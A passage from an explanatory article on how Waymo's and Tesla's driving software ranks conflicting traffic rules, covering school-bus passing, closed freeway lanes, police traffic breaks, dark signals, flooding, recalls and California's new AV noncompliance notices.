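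His example was a stopped delivery truck. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they shouldn't obstruct traffic either. A human would cross the line to get around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same. A good driver would first check that the truck wasn't about to move and that the oncoming lane would stay clear long enough to pass. Censi and colleagues wanted regulators to help rank such rules, but here the company seems to have ranked them alone.

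Bindley also reports that a Waymo at a four-way stop with several lanes set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signalling. Human drivers often set off together like this because the neighbouring car is already holding up the cross traffic. But not signalling saves no time, so it looks more like a mistake than a choice. Ludwick wouldn't comment on particular incidents.

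In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn at a junction with a no-U-turn sign. A good driver would have turned round somewhere legal. The officers stopped the car and spoke to a Waymo operator through its speaker, who apologised and said the company would look into it. They couldn't write a ticket because California had no way to cite a car without a driver. Their account doesn't show whether the cameras missed the sign, the stored map lacked it, or the planner ranked it too low, so the case could belong to any of the four kinds.

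Rolling through stop signs is another tempting way to break the law. One of Bindley's interviewees had heard of a Waymo doing it, but the company says its cars should stop completely. Tesla deliberately programmed rolling stops into its Full Self-Driving software. A human must supervise that software at all times, so the cars that use it aren't AVs in the sense used here. In February 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 of them because the software could pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. It did so only where the speed limit was 30 mph or lower, visibility was good, and it detected no relevant vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

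These conditions specify a rolling stop fairly carefully, and many human drivers take less care. But the conditions depend on what the car has detected, and a full stop would give it a few more seconds to detect a cyclist it missed on the approach. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla disabled the feature with a software update.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a broader inquiry, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, into reports that the supervised software had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes. These reports are hard to compare with Waymo's record because a supervising human can prevent violations, which hides some of the software's mistakes. Any violation that does happen means the human also didn't intervene in time. NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving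 on freeways* (2026).

### School buses and the wrong priority

Education Week (2026) explains that every American state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus stopped on a two-lane road without a median. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. The bus was unloading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the bus, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. A good driver would have waited until the lights went off and the arm folded back.

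Waymo explained the cause of such incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars also follow a rule against impeding priority vehicles, which include school buses. A car waiting for a bus could therefore calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. Waymo had used this rule before without this problem. The violations began after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions.

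On this account the ranking was probably wrong all along, but it did no harm until the new predictions brought the two rules into conflict. A company that tests its ranking with one prediction system can't assume that the ranking will work with the next.

By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritized keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. But the Austin school district told NHTSA that five more incidents happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

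The district had documented 19 violations by then, and asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils arrive and leave. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Keeping the cars away for a few hours a day would have protected the children even before anyone found the fault.

A later case had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Investigators from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past.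 Six vehicles passed the bus in all.

The human made this perception error. A specification can allow for such errors by comparing their consequences. Waiting for a bus that has turned its lights off delays the car by a minute or so, while passing one that is still loading could kill a child. A car that has some evidence of flashing lights should therefore need more than a single "No" before it moves.

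Incidents continued into the spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on 25 March, while children were boarding a school bus. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 remedy had worked, because most known violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

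Waymo said in 2025 that an update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The claim is hard to check because violations by human drivers and by Waymo's cars are counted differently. Human drivers break school-bus laws an estimated 42 million times a year, but that figure comes from surveys, while cameras on Austin's school buses recorded many of the Waymo violations. A city without such cameras would probably find fewer violations by the same cars.

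### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Drivers must also keep out of lanes that road workers have closed. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars repeatedly entered such lanes in 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figures for the autumn.

| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
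| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones | Temporary limits on freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway pause, then a recall of 3,871 cars and a software update in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | California's freeway ban on 11 November |
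| 9 November | Three more incidents | Nationwide freeway pause and a recall of 4,488 cars |

In Phoenix the cars failed to recognise the closures. Waymo said that in the May incidents the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better perception would help a car that mistakes cones for harmless objects, but a car that recognises the cones and still drives between them to avoid another hazard needs its priorities ranked differently.

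A good driver treats a line of cones much like a wall, slowing behind the traffic in the open lane if necessary. One who entered the closed lane by mistake would slow right down and leave at the first safe opening. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that entered a construction zone in May, said his car sped up instead.

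The June update addressed both causes. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which is a sensible precaution because the car doesn't need to be certain. Eleven more incidents followed in the autumn, so the update didn't solve the problem. Without knowing how many miles the cars drove before and after the update, we can't tell whether it made incidents rarer.

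California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to AV companies, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the recent incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

The lack of reported collisions in the table's 24 incursions is weak reassurance. Even if the incursions were independent, that record would be compatible with a true collision risk of nearly 12% per incursion, by the same reasoning that applies to miles driven without a death. Several happened at the same place and time, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent cases would.

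Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets. On 19 November it filed the recall while still developing a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The reported conditions don't include a required level of reliability.

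### Situations the rules didn't cover

#### The police traffic break

In a traffic break, one or more police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that somebody can clear debris or an accident ahead. No sign tells drivers to stay behind. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed back because it seemed obvious that the officer didn't want to be passed.

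On 6 November 2026 a Waymo encountered a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It came close behind a patrol car, signalled and tried to pass, briefly driving on the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. By Waymo's description, the June update improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, a condition that a traffic break on an open freeway wouldn't meet.

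This looks like a missing rule, although the video doesn't show whether the software misread the patrol car. A rule against ever passing a police car with its lights on would be too simple, because traffic should normally pass one parked on the shoulder, slowly and with plenty of room. The rule has to depend on what the police car is doing. It also has to specify how much weaving counts as a traffic break, since officers on the way to an emergency change lanes too.

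#### An officer's hand signal

The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes from the company's filing. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

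A good driver would have remembered the instruction. The car behaved as though the duty to stop lasted only while it could see the officer. Temporal logic can express the difference:

**G**( officer signals stop ⇒ ( stay stopped **U** officer signals go ) ).

**G** again means "at every moment", and **U** means "until". Under this formula, the car must keep waiting even if it loses sight of the officer. If the officer walks away without waving it on, it must wait forever, much like the car at the four-way stop. A usable rule needs another way to end the wait, for example when the car can see the junction clearly, nobody is directing traffic, and the lights are working.

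Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash. Hogan raises further questions that anyone writing such a rule would have to answer, including what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer.

#### Dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals on major roads. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a careful human would. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

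An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Ten workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes.

The rule for dark signals was sound, but there was no rule for a car whose request goes unanswered. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that AVs are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure. Stopping is usually safe for one car on a quiet street, but it can block a city when hundreds of cars do it at once. This problem is easy to overlook when writing a specification for a single car, because human drivers don't all rely on the same office for answers.

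Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company later announced changes to its emergency procedures and a fleetwide update to help the cars cross such junctions "more decisively". If the cars request confirmation less often, that should prevent backlogs, but it also removes a check on their mistakes. The Austin school bus case suggests that this check is less reliable than it sounds.

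#### Flooded roads

A good driver stops before reaching water of unknown depth. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its cars might detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Perception was good enough to detect the danger, but the required response was too weak. The company recalled more than 3,000 cars and applied an interim remedy to all of them. In May it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

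### California's notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a *notice of AV noncompliance* when an AV commits a moving violation, such as running a red light or failing to yield to a pedestrian. The notice goes to the manufacturer, since there is no driver to receive it. The manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer asks for a priority review because the car's behaviour was a clear or potential danger to others (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*).

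The DMV then reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides what the manufacturer must correct. If the manufacturer can't correct the fault, or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. The DMV can limit the size of a fleet, where and how fast it drives, and in what weather.

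A notice does not carry the fines and licence points that human drivers get. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Popular Science that this is "an indirect mechanism to enforcement". Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compared it to the way regulators treat power plants, which can lose their permits if they pollute too much.

Waymo's parking record suggests that small fines would achieve little. Parking tickets go to a car's owner, so cities could always ticket robotaxis. Waymo received 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024 and 4,178 in 2025, and has paid or owes nearly $1 million for the period from January 2025 to July 2026. Its fleet grew, which explains part of the increase. But 577 of the tickets came from one stretch of road near Pier 39, where a human driver would probably have stopped parking after the first few. The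 threat of losing a permit is much stronger, since a company can't operate without one.

Notices could also give the public some say over when robotaxis deliberately break the law. An officer who sees a Waymo cross a double line to pass a delivery truck could issue a notice, and the DMV would then have to decide whether to tolerate the practice across the whole fleet.

The same regulations allow local emergency officials to order AVs out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. In Austin, as many as five Waymos had blocked police and ambulance crews on their way to a shooting, according to Popular Science. Officials can use an order to leave as a temporary rule when the car can't identify the emergency from its own rules.

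Little is publicly known about how police have used the notices. In its reported reasons for the freeway ban, the DMV referred to the incidents and did not mention notices. A CNN analysis of federal records and social-media footage had earlier found hundreds of driverless cars running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic or ignoring road closures, but such a collection can't show how often cars break the rules. If the DMV published every notice with the rule the car broke, and companies published how many miles their cars drove in the same areas, researchers could start to calculate a rate, though it would leave out violations that no officer saw.
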